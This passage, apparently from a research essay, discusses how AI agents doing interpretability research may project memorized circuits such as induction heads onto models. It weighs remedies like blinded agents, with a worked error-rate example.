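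The delay would probably help less with famous circuits. HYVE's tags, such as "router" and "aggregator", are specific to the benchmark, so the agent has little reason to think of them until it sees the list. But it already knows the term "induction head" and can still think of it when the instructions leave it out. Omitting the term is still worthwhile because it takes no extra work, and Kundu's prompt, which mentioned induction heads, led to several reported induction heads that hardly behaved like them. If the agent has to choose from a list at the end, "none of these" should be one of the choices.

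A more thorough remedy is to use a language model that was not trained on the relevant papers. Khan and colleagues' arithmetic case came close to this, since the paper on that circuit was probably not in the language models' training data. But no model trained on the paper was given the same test, so the case doesn't show what difference that training would have made.

Using an agent whose training data predates a finding works only for recent findings. Induction heads have been in the literature since 2021 and the IOI circuit since 2022, and language models with earlier cutoffs are too weak to run these experiments. To study these circuits, someone would have to train a capable model on text that excludes the papers, blog posts, tutorials and code that describe them. That would be very expensive, and it would also remove the warnings about backup heads and other look-alikes from the training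 data.

### Is it worth changing the workflow?

Ríos-García and colleagues found that an agent's *scaffold*, the workflow and tools around its language model, explained little of the variation in scientific performance. This is a reason for caution about all the procedures above, though some scaffolds may still help. In Yu and colleagues' tests on altered laws, the EpiCompass workflow made a useful difference, adding 6 to 15 percentage points to a given model. The choice of model mattered more, as the best plain agent beat the worst by 29 points.

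A better model is probably the first thing to try for better results in general, but it is less clear that it would reduce projection, because it may also have memorized more of the literature. In Haklay and colleagues' recall test, Claude recalled far more of the IOI circuit than GPT-5 did, so it had more to project. A workflow that requires the agent to record rival explanations and their predictions also gives reviewers something to check, even if the agent's accuracy stays the same.

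### What a blinded agent would miss

An agent that can't use familiar explanations should read them into models less often, but it may also miss a known mechanism that is there. Huang and colleagues' agents recovered the published part of a law far more often when their language models had learned the original formula, and an agent without familiar explanations would probably lose some of that advantage.

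Whether blinding an agent is worthwhile depends on how common the mechanism is. In an invented example, an informed agent misses a famous mechanism in 10% of the models that have it and falsely reports it in 35% of those that don't. A blinded agent misses it in 30% and falsely reports it in 10%.

| Share of models with the mechanism | Informed agent's errors per 100 models | Blinded agent's errors per 100 models |
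|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 | 26 |
| 56% | 21 | 21 |
| 20% | 30 | 14 |

With these rates, the informed agent is better for ordinary transformers, where induction heads are common, and the blinded agent is better for architectures where they are rare. If a false report does twice as much harm as a miss, the blinded agent is better whenever fewer than about 71% of models have induction heads.

A false report may well do more harm than a miss, because other researchers could build on it. In some misses, the agent also describes the mechanism correctly and only fails to name it. If a blinded agent writes that a head "finds an earlier copy of the current token and copies the token after it", any specialist will recognise an induction head. A miss is more serious when the agent never thinks of the experiment that would have revealed the mechanism.

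Running both kinds of agent would avoid some of this trade-off. The blinded agent would first write down what each component does. An informed agent would then read these descriptions, suggest known mechanisms that might fit, and run an experiment that would give different results depending on whether the known mechanism or the blinded description is correct. A second run is cheap at HYVE's prices. The main burden would be the time a person spends on the components where the two agents still disagree.
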